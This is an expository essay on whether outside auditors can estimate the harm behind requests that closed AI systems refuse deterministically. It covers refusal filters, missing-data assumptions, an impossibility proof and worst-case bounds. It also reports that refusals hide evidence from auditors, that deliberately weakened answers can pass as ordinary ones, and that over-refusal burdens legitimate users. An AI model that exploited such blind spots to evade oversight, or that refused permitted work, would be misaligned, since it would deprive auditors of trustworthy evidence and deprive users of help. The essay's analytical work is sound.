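# Deterministic refusal and outside audits: what can be known about the harm of requests a closed AI system declines

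## What an auditor sees when a system declines a request

Commercial AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini decline some of what people ask of them. A user asks how to culture a pathogen or break into a server, and gets an apology or an error code instead of an answer. Developers build in these refusals to prevent harm. How much harm a refusal prevents depends on what the answer would have contained, but the user never received that answer and, in many cases, the system never wrote it.

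This makes refusals awkward to check from outside. An audit, as Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it, is a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed beforehand. The auditor may be on the company's staff, may be an independent party that the company hires, or may be a third party such as a regulator or a journalist. With a closed system, where the company keeps the model and its filters on its own servers, an outsider commonly has only black-box access. An earlier paper by Cen and Alur, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, defines this as the ability to choose inputs and observe the outputs "but nothing further". When the system declines, the output is the refusal. The auditor comes away with the request and the fact that it failed. (Some auditors get more than this, on terms that the company sets.)

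An auditor who repeats a request that the system declines only some of the time will eventually get an answer to read. Under *deterministic refusal*, the system declines certain requests every time, so repeating them never produces an answer.

### Where a refusal can arise

In a deployed product, several components can each stop a request, not just one model. The *refusal policy* is the combined rule, across all these components, that determines the probability of declining each request.

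One component is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline some requests. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, these refusals arrive as ordinary text, while classifier refusals and input errors carry machine-readable codes. An auditor therefore has to recognise the model's refusals by reading them or by running a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Open-source detectors perform much worse than proprietary models, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

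The second layer is a filter, usually a classifier, which is a separate AI system that reads the request, or the answer as the model writes it, and blocks what it scores as dangerous. The sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has an empty content field, the stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber", a one-sentence explanation, and a count of 412 tokens read and none written. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, leaving a fragment that Anthropic tells developers to discard. Google's interface returns less information. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request fails with an error and the blocked content is not returned. The error code "safety" covers both blocked requests and blocked responses, so an auditor cannot tell from the code alone whether the model wrote any of an answer.

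Some refusals result from account rules that apply regardless of what a request contains, so an auditor can learn almost nothing about the request from them. After a high-confidence policy violation, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request under that identifier returns an error. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold and the organisation has not labelled its individual users. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

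Some systems send a request to another model after declining it. Anthropic does this automatically in Claude's own apps, but customers who use the programming interface have to turn it on themselves. The user sees the second model's answer but not the first's.

Well-equipped outside auditors see much the same as everyone else. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records a classifier refusal as a stop reason with a policy category and an explanation.

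A small experiment gives some idea of what happens inside a system that declines requests. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, placed a filter called Jev around a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested the combination on 970 prompts. In one configuration, Jev blocked the prompts it scored as most dangerous, passed those it scored as safest, and let the model answer the rest but checked those answers. Jev blocked 662 prompts at the input, the model refused 15, Jev blocked 13 finished answers, and the remaining 280 answers went through. Because the experimenters had the 13 blocked answers, one experimenter could read them and found that seven were harmful and six were safe.

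Thirteen answers from a weak model can't support a general rate, but an outside auditor of the same pipeline would have had even less evidence, seeing 690 refusals and no withheld text. For the 662 prompts blocked at the input, a live system would not have generated any text, so someone would have to run the model with the filter off to produce it.

### Three meanings of "the harm of declined requests"

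"The harm" can refer to at least three quantities, and people who disagree about whether an auditor can know it are sometimes talking about different ones.

The narrowest sense of harm is how dangerous the withheld text would be in itself. A competent grader who had the text could score that danger, but the request is only a rough guide to it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also checked a random sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to prompts labelled harmful, and found that six were safe. *Safe responses matter* (2026) attributes over-refusal in models that handle both images and text to input filters, which score the request without considering the actual output. A filter's score also doesn't necessarily measure severity. Google's filters block content according to the probability that it is unsafe, and Google warns that content with a low probability can still carry severe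 harm.

*Counterfactual harm* is the harm that would have occurred if the system had answered. It depends on who is asking as well as on the text. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same helpful answer is harmless if the user is preparing a July 4th show but harmful if they are building explosives. Counterfactual harm also depends on what the person could have found elsewhere. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it described the danger as "uplift", meaning help towards causing serious harm that a malicious actor could not have got from other sources such as a search engine. A document that anyone can download may score high on hazard but close to zero on uplift.

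The *harm of refusing* is the loss to a user, or to others, because the system declined. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a large example. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. Two months later, a narrower classifier cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic still keeps a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. It widened the margin for the later Fable 5.1 because that model had stronger hacking skills, though Fable 5.1's classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

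A person whose request was declined can at least describe the harm of the refusal, but nobody can give a similar account of hazard or counterfactual harm. The statistical problem is mainly about those two.

### Notation and a worked example

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies the auditor's problem in a simpler system, a classifier that may abstain from a prediction when it is unsure. The paper's opening example is an image-recognition service with a free version, which abstains on some images, and a paid version, which never does. A customer wants to know how good the paid version is but can query only the free one. Similarly, an auditor wants to know how harmful a system's answers would be but can't see the ones it withholds.

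Let X be a request, and let R be 1 if the system declines it and 0 if the system answers. The refusal probability π(x) = P(R = 1 | X = x) is the chance that the system declines a request of kind x. Let H be the harm of the answer, from 0 to a maximum M. For a declined request, H is the harm that an answer would have done. The auditor sees H only when the system answers (R = 0).

There are two targets. E[H | R = 1] is the average harm behind the declined requests, and E[H] is the average harm over all requests if the system answered every one. A line of arithmetic ties them together:

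E[H] = P(R = 0) · E[H | R = 0] + P(R = 1) · E[H | R = 1]

An auditor with a record of the traffic and its answers can work out everything on the right except the last factor.

Now take an imaginary system that receives 1,000,000 requests. It declines 4% of them, or 40,000, and answers the other 960,000. Reviewers read the answers and find that 0.1% are harmful, which makes 960. Score each harmful answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, so that M = 1. Then

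E[H] = 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × E[H | R = 1] = 0.00096 + 0.04 × E[H | R = 1]

and the 40,000 declined requests contribute an unknown number of harmful cases. If they were just like the answered ones, they would contribute 40. Nobody expects that, since the whole purpose of the filters is to pick out the dangerous requests.

The figures are invented, though the 4% is not far-fetched. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. (A session can contain many requests, and the figure includes rerouted ones, so the match is loose.)

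The notation overstates what the auditor can see in two ways. First, it treats H as visible whenever the system answers. That is reasonable for hazard, since a reviewer can grade the text, but optimistic for counterfactual harm, since the reviewer rarely learns what the user did next. Second, it treats R as visible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a model) about interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests to help develop frontier language models. An auditor could mistake an answer that a developer has deliberately weakened for an ordinary one and record it as R = 0.

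### Identification, and the two conditions it needs

Statisticians separate two questions that are easy to confuse. *Identification* is the question of whether unlimited data of the kind available would determine a quantity, and *estimation* is the question of how to calculate it from the data in hand, and how precisely. Choe and colleagues describe this as the difference between "what" to estimate and "how".

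In the example, the harm rate among answered requests is identified. The auditor has observed 960 harmful cases, and ten times the traffic would make the estimate more precise. It would also raise the number of refusals from 40,000 to 400,000, but those requests would still have no answers to examine, so the larger sample would not help the auditor estimate their harm rate. For that, the auditor needs some reason to think that the answered requests carry information about the declined ones, and the standard reason has two parts.

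The first is that harm is *missing at random*. Among requests that look alike to the auditor, being declined must be unrelated to how harmful the answer would be; in symbols, H is independent of R given X. Despite its name, the condition allows a system to decline chemistry questions far more often than cookery questions. But among chemistry questions the auditor cannot tell apart, the system must not tend to decline the ones whose answers would be more harmful.

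For ordinary classifiers, Choe and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data. The score depends on the true label, which the classifier never sees, so its decision to abstain cannot depend on that label. This argument does not fully apply to a chatbot with filters. A language model can write different answers to the same prompt, and an output filter reads each one and stops those it scores as dangerous. Among identical requests, the missing answers will therefore tend to be the more dangerous ones. The argument also fails when refusals depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose two people send the same sentence and the system declines only the flagged one. If the flag has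 any predictive value, that person was also more likely to misuse the answer. An auditor who could see the flag could compare flagged users only with each other, but the flag is internal to the company.

The second part is *positivity*, also called overlap. Every kind of request must have at least some small chance ε of an answer, so π(x) never exceeds 1 − ε. Suppose the system declines a certain kind of weapons question 99 times in 100. If harm is missing at random, the auditor can use the one answer to estimate the harm of the 99 they did not see. If the system always declines such questions, the auditor has no answer to estimate from. Choe and colleagues conclude that the score is then unidentifiable, because a classifier can do arbitrarily badly on the cases where it always abstains.

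Neither condition implies the other. A system that always declined a fixed list of questions, regardless of the user or the answer, would satisfy the first condition but not the second. A system that let through a few of its mildest answers to every kind of question would do the reverse.

### Test prompts and live traffic

An average such as E[H] depends on the population of requests it is taken over, and auditors usually assemble their own. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public test sets with an adversarial one that the firm developed itself. Such collections deliberately contain a high proportion of dangerous questions. Of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's 970 prompts, 720 were labelled harmful, and the configuration described above declined 71% of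 all 970. Real users send a very different mix. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations modelled on production data, and still says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

With test prompts, the auditor knows exactly what went in, can send it again, and can change a word to see whether the refusal goes away. They are useful for studying π(x) and, when the system answers, hazard. They are close to useless for studying counterfactual harm, because that depends on the intentions of live users, and an auditor who asks how to make a nerve agent doesn't intend to make one. The company has records of what live users asked (Anthropic, for instance, keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days), but outsiders usually don't.

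So an auditor of the imaginary system could send it 10,000 prompts and learn a good deal about which ones it declines, but not how often the public sends similar ones. Even the 4% would have to come from the company. A developer's published test results may also describe a different refusal policy from the one users meet. OpenAI, for example, ran its tests on difficult conversations with the system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the model's own behaviour.

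## The case that the harm of declined requests cannot be known

Suppose the company behind the imaginary system gives an auditor far more than outsiders usually get. The auditor receives a complete log of live traffic, as long as they like, with every request, refusal and answer, and has reviewers who grade the harm of each answer without error. The auditor lacks only the answers the system withheld. On the impossibility view, if the system declines some kinds of request every time, even this auditor cannot use any statistical method to work out the harm of those requests.

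### Two worlds with the same log

The proof describes two worlds in which the auditor would receive the same log. Both have the imaginary system's million requests, with the same 40,000 refusals and the same 960 harmful answers. In the harmless world, none of the 40,000 withheld answers would have done any harm. In the harmful world, all of them would have. The average harm if the system had answered everything is then

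harmless world: E[H] = 0.00096 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.00096

harmful world: E[H] = 0.00096 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04096

An estimator is a rule that computes a number from a log, possibly using random draws. The log has the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimator's output does too. But the true values are 0.04 apart, and no number is less than 0.02 away from both. So in at least one of the two worlds, the estimator is off by 0.02 or more at least half the time. A log of a billion requests would not help, because its distribution would also be the same in both worlds.

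Starting from an informed opinion doesn't solve this problem. An auditor who initially thinks the harmless world is nine times as likely as the harmful one should still think so after reading the log, because any given log is equally probable in both worlds.

Choosing the prompts does not help the auditor either. The reply to the auditor's first prompt has the same distribution in both worlds, so the choice of the next prompt does too, and so on through the whole exchange. The auditor can reword a declined prompt until the system answers, but using that answer to judge the original prompt requires assuming that similar requests get similarly harmful answers.

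The argument works for any two worlds that the auditor cannot rule out, so it does not depend on the implausible ones in which all 40,000 withheld answers were harmful or none were. For example, a filter might block questions about pathogens before the model writes anything. In one world the model is poor at virology and would have written vague or mistaken protocols, so 5% of the withheld answers would have been harmful. In the other it would have written working protocols, and 50% would have been harmful. The log is the same in both worlds, but E[H] is 0.00296 in the first and 0.02096 in the second.

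An auditor can tell from the requests themselves that a question about nerve agents is clearly more dangerous than one about bread. But the auditor knows this from chemistry, not from the system's behaviour, and knowing it doesn't show how good the system's answer would have been.

### Why it matters that the refusals are deterministic

Random refusal also hides a system's answers, but deterministic refusal is a special case because it changes what an auditor gains by assuming that harm is missing at random.

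If the system answers a kind of question even occasionally, an auditor who assumes the data are missing at random can use the log to rule out at least one of the two worlds. But R is always 1 for a kind of question the system never answers, and a constant cannot be related to harm. Missing at random then holds in both worlds, so assuming it rules out neither.

An auditor might try to restore positivity by sorting requests into broader groups. Chemistry questions as a whole, for example, include many that the system answers. But within a group that broad, the filter picks out the dangerous questions to decline, so harm is no longer missing at random. Narrower groups may restore that condition, but some of them will contain no answered requests, so positivity fails again.

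### Abstentions as missing data

Choe and colleagues work out the same problem for classifiers that abstain. Their target, the *counterfactual score*, is the average score a classifier would earn if it had to make a prediction on every input. With harm in place of the score, this is E[H]. When harm is missing at random and positivity holds, their identification formula becomes

E[H] = E[μ₀(X)], where μ₀(x) = E[H | R = 0, X = x]

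Here μ₀(x) is the average harm of the system's answers to requests of kind x. Positivity guarantees that the system answers some requests of every kind, so μ₀(x) is always defined. Under missing at random, the answered requests of each kind have the same average harm as all requests of that kind, so μ₀(x) = E[H | X = x]. Averaging μ₀(x) over the mix of requests gives E[H].

If the system always declines a kind of request, μ₀(x) is an average over no cases, so the derivation fails at its first step. Choe and colleagues allow one exception, for strong assumptions about the classifier's overall structure. Those assumptions would have to come from outside the data.

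They also argue that the hidden quantity matters because a system that abstains where it is weak can look better than it is. In one of their simulations, classifier A would be right on 86% of all inputs and classifier B on 74%. On the inputs where each made a prediction, A is right 86% of the time and B 81%, because B abstains on many of the inputs it would get wrong. As a real-world example, they cite a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

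### How the estimators fail

Statisticians have three standard ways to estimate E[H] from data of this kind, and deterministic refusal defeats each of them differently.

*Inverse probability weighting* counts each answered request 1/(1 − π(x)) times, where π(x) is the probability that the system declines a request of kind x. If the system answers a kind of question one time in 100, each answered request counts 100 times, once for itself and 99 times for the declined ones. If the system never answers, the weight is 1/0, which is undefined. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) describes the same division by zero in medical studies where some patients could never have received a treatment.

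In practice, the auditor may not notice the failure. None of the requests that the system always refuses have answers to weight, so their term is 0/0, which Choe and colleagues set to 0 by convention in their formulas. If all 40,000 refusals in the imaginary log are deterministic, weighting then gives 960 / 1,000,000 = 0.00096, the correct value in the harmless world. The result looks ordinary, but it depends on an assumption nobody chose to make, that every withheld answer would have been harmless.

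*Regression* fits a model of harm to the answered requests and uses it to predict harm for the rest. For kinds of request that the system always declines, this is extrapolation. Suppose the auditor scores requests for danger from 0 to 10 and the system declines everything above 8. Suppose also that 0.2% of answers are harmful at a score of 7 and 0.4% at 8. A straight line through those two rates predicts 0.8% at 10. A curve that doubles with each point predicts 1.6%. A model in which dangerous knowledge begins just above 8 could predict nearly 100%. All three models fit the two observed rates exactly.

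More flexible methods have the same problem. Zivich and colleagues distinguish deterministic gaps in the data from accidental ones, where a case could have occurred but happened not to. A statistical model can fill an accidental gap if its form is right. Machine learning relaxes that requirement but doesn't remove it. In a small worked example, they describe estimating the probability of treatment with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The estimates are close to those of a simple logistic model when each final branch of a tree must contain at least ten observations, but lowering the minimum to five can produce an estimated probability of zero, which again leads to division by zero.

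The method that Choe and colleagues recommend is the *doubly robust* estimator, which combines the other two. For each request it takes the regression's prediction and, if the system answered, adds a weighted correction for the prediction's error:

estimate = average of [ μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Rᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Hᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ)) ]

The hats mark quantities that the auditor has to estimate. The attraction is that errors in the two parts multiply. The bias is at most

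(1/ε) × (error in π̂) × (error in μ̂₀)

where each error is a root-mean-square average over requests. If either part is exactly right, the bias is zero, and if both are slightly wrong, it is small. The trouble is the factor 1/ε. Suppose both errors are 0.05. With ε = 0.2 the bias is at most 0.0125, which an auditor might accept. With ε = 0.001 the limit is 2.5, on a scale of harm that runs only from 0 to 1, so it excludes nothing. At ε = 0 there is no limit. The correction term also vanishes for every request that the system declines, since 1 − R is then 0. On always-declined kinds the doubly robust estimator consists entirely of the regression's extrapolation.

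### What happened when the method was tested

Choe and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data in which positivity held. In each run, two classifiers predicted which side of a line each of 2,000 points in a square lay on, with 15% of the labels flipped at random. Each classifier abstained 80% of the time near its decision boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere, so ε was 0.2. They computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the two counterfactual scores. A sound method's intervals should miss the true difference in about 5% of runs. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, estimating π and μ₀ with either a random forest or a "super learner", which combines several prediction methods.

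| Method | Intervals that missed, random forest | Intervals that missed, super learner |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 64% | 91% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14% | 3% |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 5% |

Intervals from weighting with the super learner also rarely missed the true value, but they were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. With simple linear models for π and μ₀, the doubly robust intervals missed in almost every run, because the true functions were not linear. So the method works when positivity holds and the auditor's models are flexible enough.

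In a further test, the researchers lowered ε from 0.5 to 0.1, and the intervals began to miss the true value too often once ε fell below 0.2. That threshold is specific to this simulation, but it shows that the method can become unreliable well before refusals become deterministic.

The second set of tests used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The researchers had the classifiers' hidden predictions, so they could check each interval against the true difference on 5,000 images. In one scenario the true difference was −0.029 and the interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028. In another, two classifiers shared an underlying predictor but abstained at random according to different rules. The true difference was zero, and the interval ran from −0.014 to 0.008.

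The remaining scenario looks like a counterexample to the impossibility result. Two classifiers again shared a predictor, but this time they abstained deterministically, A whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 and B whenever it fell below 0.5. This violated positivity, yet the interval, from −0.005 to 0.018, still contained the true difference of zero.

Choe and colleagues attribute this to coincidence. The two classifiers abstained on similar images, and their average scores on those hidden images were also similar, 0.604 for A and 0.576 for B. If the method extrapolates badly for both classifiers in much the same way, most of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. An auditor trying to estimate the harm behind a single system's refusals has no second estimate to subtract. And the researchers knew the hidden scores were similar only because they had the hidden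 predictions.

### When positivity holds but the data are still too thin

A quantity can be identified yet require far too much data to estimate in practice. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs an extreme case. An agent moves through a corridor, and at every step the logged policy gives each of three actions a probability of at least 1/6. The aim is to estimate how well an agent would do if it always chose "continue". Two candidate environments differ only in what "continue" does at the first step, and any other action later erases the evidence of that difference. A logged episode is therefore informative only if the agent continued at every step.

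The share of informative episodes falls by a third with each added step. To pick the right environment 90% of the time, an optimal estimator needs 43 episodes when the task has 4 steps and 143,982 when it has 24.

This matters for refusals when harm builds up over a long conversation or an agent's task. Suppose a dangerous project needs ten answers, and the system independently declines each request nine times in ten. Every request satisfies positivity with ε = 0.1, but only one attempt in ten billion would get through all ten without a refusal, so an auditor would almost never see a completed project.

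### An error floor for auditors who must give a verdict

Auditors often have to deliver a verdict, such as whether a system is safe to deploy, and not a number. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, put the two-world argument in that form. Their subject is updates to AI agents, which may pass every offline check and still cause harm after deployment. A verifier sees a public record and must say "deploy" or "hold", or else abstain. (Here it is the auditor who abstains, not the AI system.) Suppose that a safe world and a harmful world produce public records with the same distribution. If the verifier abstains with probability r, then in at least one of the two worlds it gives the wrong verdict with probability at least

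(1 − r)/2

The verifier receives the same evidence in both worlds, so in each it outputs "deploy" with probability p, outputs "hold" with probability q, and abstains with probability r. "Deploy" is wrong in the harmful world and "hold" is wrong in the safe one, so the error probabilities are p and q. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two is at least (1 − r)/2. A verifier that abstains 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. This lower bound is zero only if the verifier always abstains.

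Behera and Payal give the example of a hospital where an agent proposes a rule that grants on-call clinicians a temporary pass to export records. The audit finds approved requests, completed tasks and no violations, but it does not show which of two configurations the hospital has. In one, every pass expires before the next shift. In the other, a separately configured program keeps some passes active, and a later change sends more patients' records through them.

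A benchmark also implements the argument in 272 matched pairs, each with a safe and a harmful version that ran for 50 rounds. All 13,600 public inputs matched byte for byte within their pairs. Nine different decision rules, from "always hold" to sophisticated sequential tests, gave the same verdicts in both versions of every pair.

This confirms that the software contains no leak, but the result was almost guaranteed, because the program that generates the pairs rejects any whose public records differ. Behera and Payal state that they built the equivalence and did not measure how common it is in production. The same reservation applies to the two worlds behind an AI system's refusals. The proof shows that they cannot be told apart from any log, but it does not show whether a particular system's true hidden harm is anywhere near that of the harmful world.

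The benchmark also tested whether a monitor could distinguish safe versions from harmful ones using new records of actual harm after deployment. By 5,000 observations, the monitor had correctly classified all 272 safe and all 272 harmful versions. In harder tests that varied the size of the safety margin, how rare the affected group was, and how many outcomes went unrecorded, it became reliable within 20,000 observations in only 4 of 18 settings.

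### Where the positivity condition comes from

None of the underlying logic is new, and Behera and Payal present their theorem as an application of standard arguments. The missing-data half goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused some data to go missing. His answer used the condition "missing at random". Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that statisticians had since used the phrase inconsistently and not always clearly.

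*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) applied the idea to cause and effect. Each patient receives one treatment, so the researcher never sees how the same patient would have fared under the other. In that sense, every causal question is a missing-data problem. The paper's condition for a fair comparison is "strongly ignorable" treatment assignment. Treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and the probability of treatment must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every set of characteristics, a requirement called positivity. A randomised trial satisfies positivity by design, because every patient has a chance of each treatment.

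Rosenbaum and Rubin also noted that in practice, when the recorded characteristics are detailed, nearly every combination occurs only once, so the observed proportion treated is almost always 0 or 1. This problem is severe for chatbots, because free-text requests are at least as varied. If an auditor sees a particular request once and the system declines it, the observed refusal rate is 100%, whatever the true π(x) is.

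Zivich and colleagues make the same distinction with a table in which all 15 people of one type received the treatment. Going untreated may have been impossible for them, or it may have had a 1% chance and not happened. The table is consistent with both, and only background knowledge can distinguish them. Similarly, a system that answers a prompt 1% of the time has about an 86% chance of declining it 15 times in a row. An answer rate of 1% starts to look unlikely only after roughly 300 refusals in a row.

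Medicine has examples of deterministic refusal. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, according to *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers. A hospital that always followed this rule would have no record of how such patients do on the drugs. Similarly, lenders never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

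The version of this argument closest to an AI system's refusals comes from online advertising. In *Exploration Scavenging*, Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) asked how a company could use the logs of its existing advertising policy to predict the results of a new one. They call evaluation "hopeless" if the old policy never takes an action that the new one always takes. In the case of refusals, the old policy declines some requests and the new policy would answer them all.

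Their main negative result goes further. It uses an example with two equally common kinds of web page, 0 and 1, and two ads, also 0 and 1. The old policy shows ad 0 on page 0 and ad 1 on page 1, and the new policy would swap them. The rewards are as follows.

| Page | Ad shown by old policy | Reward in the log | Reward of the other ad, world D | Reward of the other ad, world D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
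| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The log is identical in the two worlds, but the new policy earns nothing in D and the maximum in D′. Although the old policy showed each ad half the time, it never showed it on the pages where the new policy would. Similarly, even if a system answers 96% of all requests, those answers don't reveal the harm of a kind of request it never answers.

Langford and colleagues also found that a company can get the missing variation without randomizing, by switching among several fixed policies at times unrelated to the pages being visited. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) presents a method for logs produced by such a sequence of policies, each of which may be deterministic. An AI company that loosens a filter creates a similar change, though only for requests that at least one version of the policy answers.

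*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically when the policy is fully deterministic, and proposes using the randomness in users' clicks instead. This works for a ranked list because users still choose among the items displayed, but it doesn't carry over to refusals, which give users nothing to choose from.

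### What the result forbids

The result applies when a system always declines some kinds of request, those kinds make up a real share of the traffic, and the auditor sees only requests, refusals and answers. No method can then converge on the expected harm of declined requests, E[H | R = 1], or of all requests, E[H], as the data grow, unless the auditor adds assumptions about the unseen answers. An outsider therefore cannot infer from the log that the filters prevented a thousand serious harms, as a developer's defenders might claim, or that they mostly blocked harmless questions, as its critics might.

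The auditor can still identify the harm rate among answered requests and the share of each kind of request that the system declines. If harm is missing at random, the auditor can also identify the average harm over the kinds that the system answers at least occasionally. Choe and colleagues warn, however, that conclusions about such a subset do not carry over to the rest, and with refusals the rest includes the requests that worry people most. The result also does not rule out giving a range of possible values instead of a single estimate, though the width of that range depends on what the auditor is willing to assume.

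The argument also does not cover the harm of refusing, because auditors can observe refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that the open model Llama 3.1 declined 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 about Americans. Anyone can detect such disparities by counting refusals, but bias audits often miss them because they discard refusals before scoring the text.

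To learn how harmful deterministically refused requests are, an auditor needs evidence that would differ depending on whether the harm was high or low. The withheld answers would be enough, even for just a random sample of declined requests. Giving each request a small chance of being answered would also be enough, and Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require this. Records of what happened after people got the same help elsewhere might also work, if the auditor can argue that the cases are comparable.

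An auditor who read the withheld answers could learn how hazardous they were, but not how much harm providing them would have caused. The answers could be word for word the same in a world where a few of the people who asked were capable of using them to hurt someone and in a world where none were. Reading every answer would not tell the auditor which world is real.

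## The case that the harm can be bounded under stated assumptions

The two-world proof shows that an auditor cannot calculate the exact harm behind deterministic refusals from any log, but can still give a range. In the imaginary system, 960 answers were harmful, and the 40,000 withheld ones could have added between zero and 40,000 more. If the system had answered all million requests, between 960 and 40,960 of the answers would have been harmful.

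Economists call this approach *partial identification*. The analyst first finds every value that fits the data while assuming as little as possible, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

### The worst-case bound

The derivation takes one step. In the identity that splits E[H] between answered and declined requests, the auditor lacks only E[H | R = 1], which must lie between 0 and M. Putting in those two extremes gives the *worst-case bound*:

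P(R = 0) · E[H | R = 0] ≤ E[H] ≤ P(R = 0) · E[H | R = 0] + P(R = 1) · M

The interval's width is P(R = 1) · M, the refusal rate times the largest possible harm. In the example that is 0.04 × 1, or 40,000 requests per million. The two ends correspond to the harmless and harmful worlds in the proof. Every value in between also fits the log, so nobody can narrow the interval without further assumptions.

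The economist Charles Manski derived this bound in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988; journal version 1989) and applied it to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later. Of those 64, 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found one, the share with a home was 21/106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63/106, or 59%. An analyst who assumed that the missing men were like the others would have reported 33%. Among the women, 17 of 31 were missing, and the range was 10% to 65%.

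The two ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the survey whether men or women were more likely to find a home. An auditor comparing AI systems can face the same problem. Suppose a second system declines only 1% of requests and gives 2,000 harmful answers per million requests. With its refusals removed, it would give between 2,000 and 12,000, compared with 960 to 40,960 for the first system, so either could be more dangerous.

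In 1990 Manski applied the method to the effects of treatments, where much more data is missing because nobody both receives a treatment and goes without it. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the interval for an average effect is half as wide as the range possible without data. It often includes zero, in which case the treatment could help or hurt.

The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a related worst-case calculation for survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful, as Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. An auditor might well find a range whose top is more than 40 times its bottom too wide to be useful.

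### When the bound gives no information

The interval is this narrow only because declined requests are a small share of the traffic. For declined requests alone, the worst-case bound on expected harm, E[H | R = 1], is the whole range from 0 to M. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) states the general rule that if every outcome is missing, the best interval the data allow is the full range of possible outcomes. If a company halved its refusals, the bound on total harm would be half as wide, but the auditor would still know nothing about the harm of the remaining declined requests.

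The bound also needs a finite M. Scoring each answer as either harmful or harmless provides one, but it treats a stolen password and an epidemic as equally harmful. If the auditor counts deaths instead, there is no obvious maximum, and the upper end of the bound rises with M however low the refusal rate is. If answering one declined request would have led to ten million deaths, that request alone adds ten deaths per request to the average over a million requests.

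Manski's partial solution is to bound the share of cases above a chosen level of harm, which is possible even when the mean has no upper bound. If none of the system's answers led to more than 100 deaths, the auditor can conclude that at most 4% of all requests would have done so if answered. Making the worst case a thousand times worse changes the mean enormously but doesn't change that share. The conclusion is weak, but the auditor can reach it without specifying the largest disaster a chatbot could contribute to.

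### Finding the refusal rate

An auditor needs the refusal rate on live traffic to calculate even the width of the bounds, and test prompts can't provide it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes this as a general weakness in measuring AI harm, because a count of incidents means little without a count of the occasions on which one could have happened. Regulators of self-driving cars can use miles driven, but few other uses of AI have an equivalent.

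The company figures described earlier don't give the share of requests declined. Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% counts sessions. The share of requests declined would be far lower if a typical affected session contained one refusal and thirty answers, but it could be above 5% if refusals clustered in unusually long sessions. The auditor could instead bound the average harm per session to a range no wider than 5% of the worst harm a session could do, provided the 5% figure covers every kind of refusal, including those the model writes as ordinary text. Anthropic's later report of an 85% cut in biology-related rerouting gives only a relative change.

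Outsiders can measure refusal rates in public chat logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured them in two large research collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, using opening messages that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. One open model, Llama-2-13b-chat, declined 68% of these messages, while another, Vicuna-13b, declined 24% (537 of 2,207). Kireyev warns that these rates don't carry over to commercial products, partly because the research sites attract enthusiasts and testers. The rates are also unstable, and in the largest samples the overall refusal rate tripled during collection. If the imaginary system's rate rose from 4% to 12%, its worst-case bound would be three times as wide.

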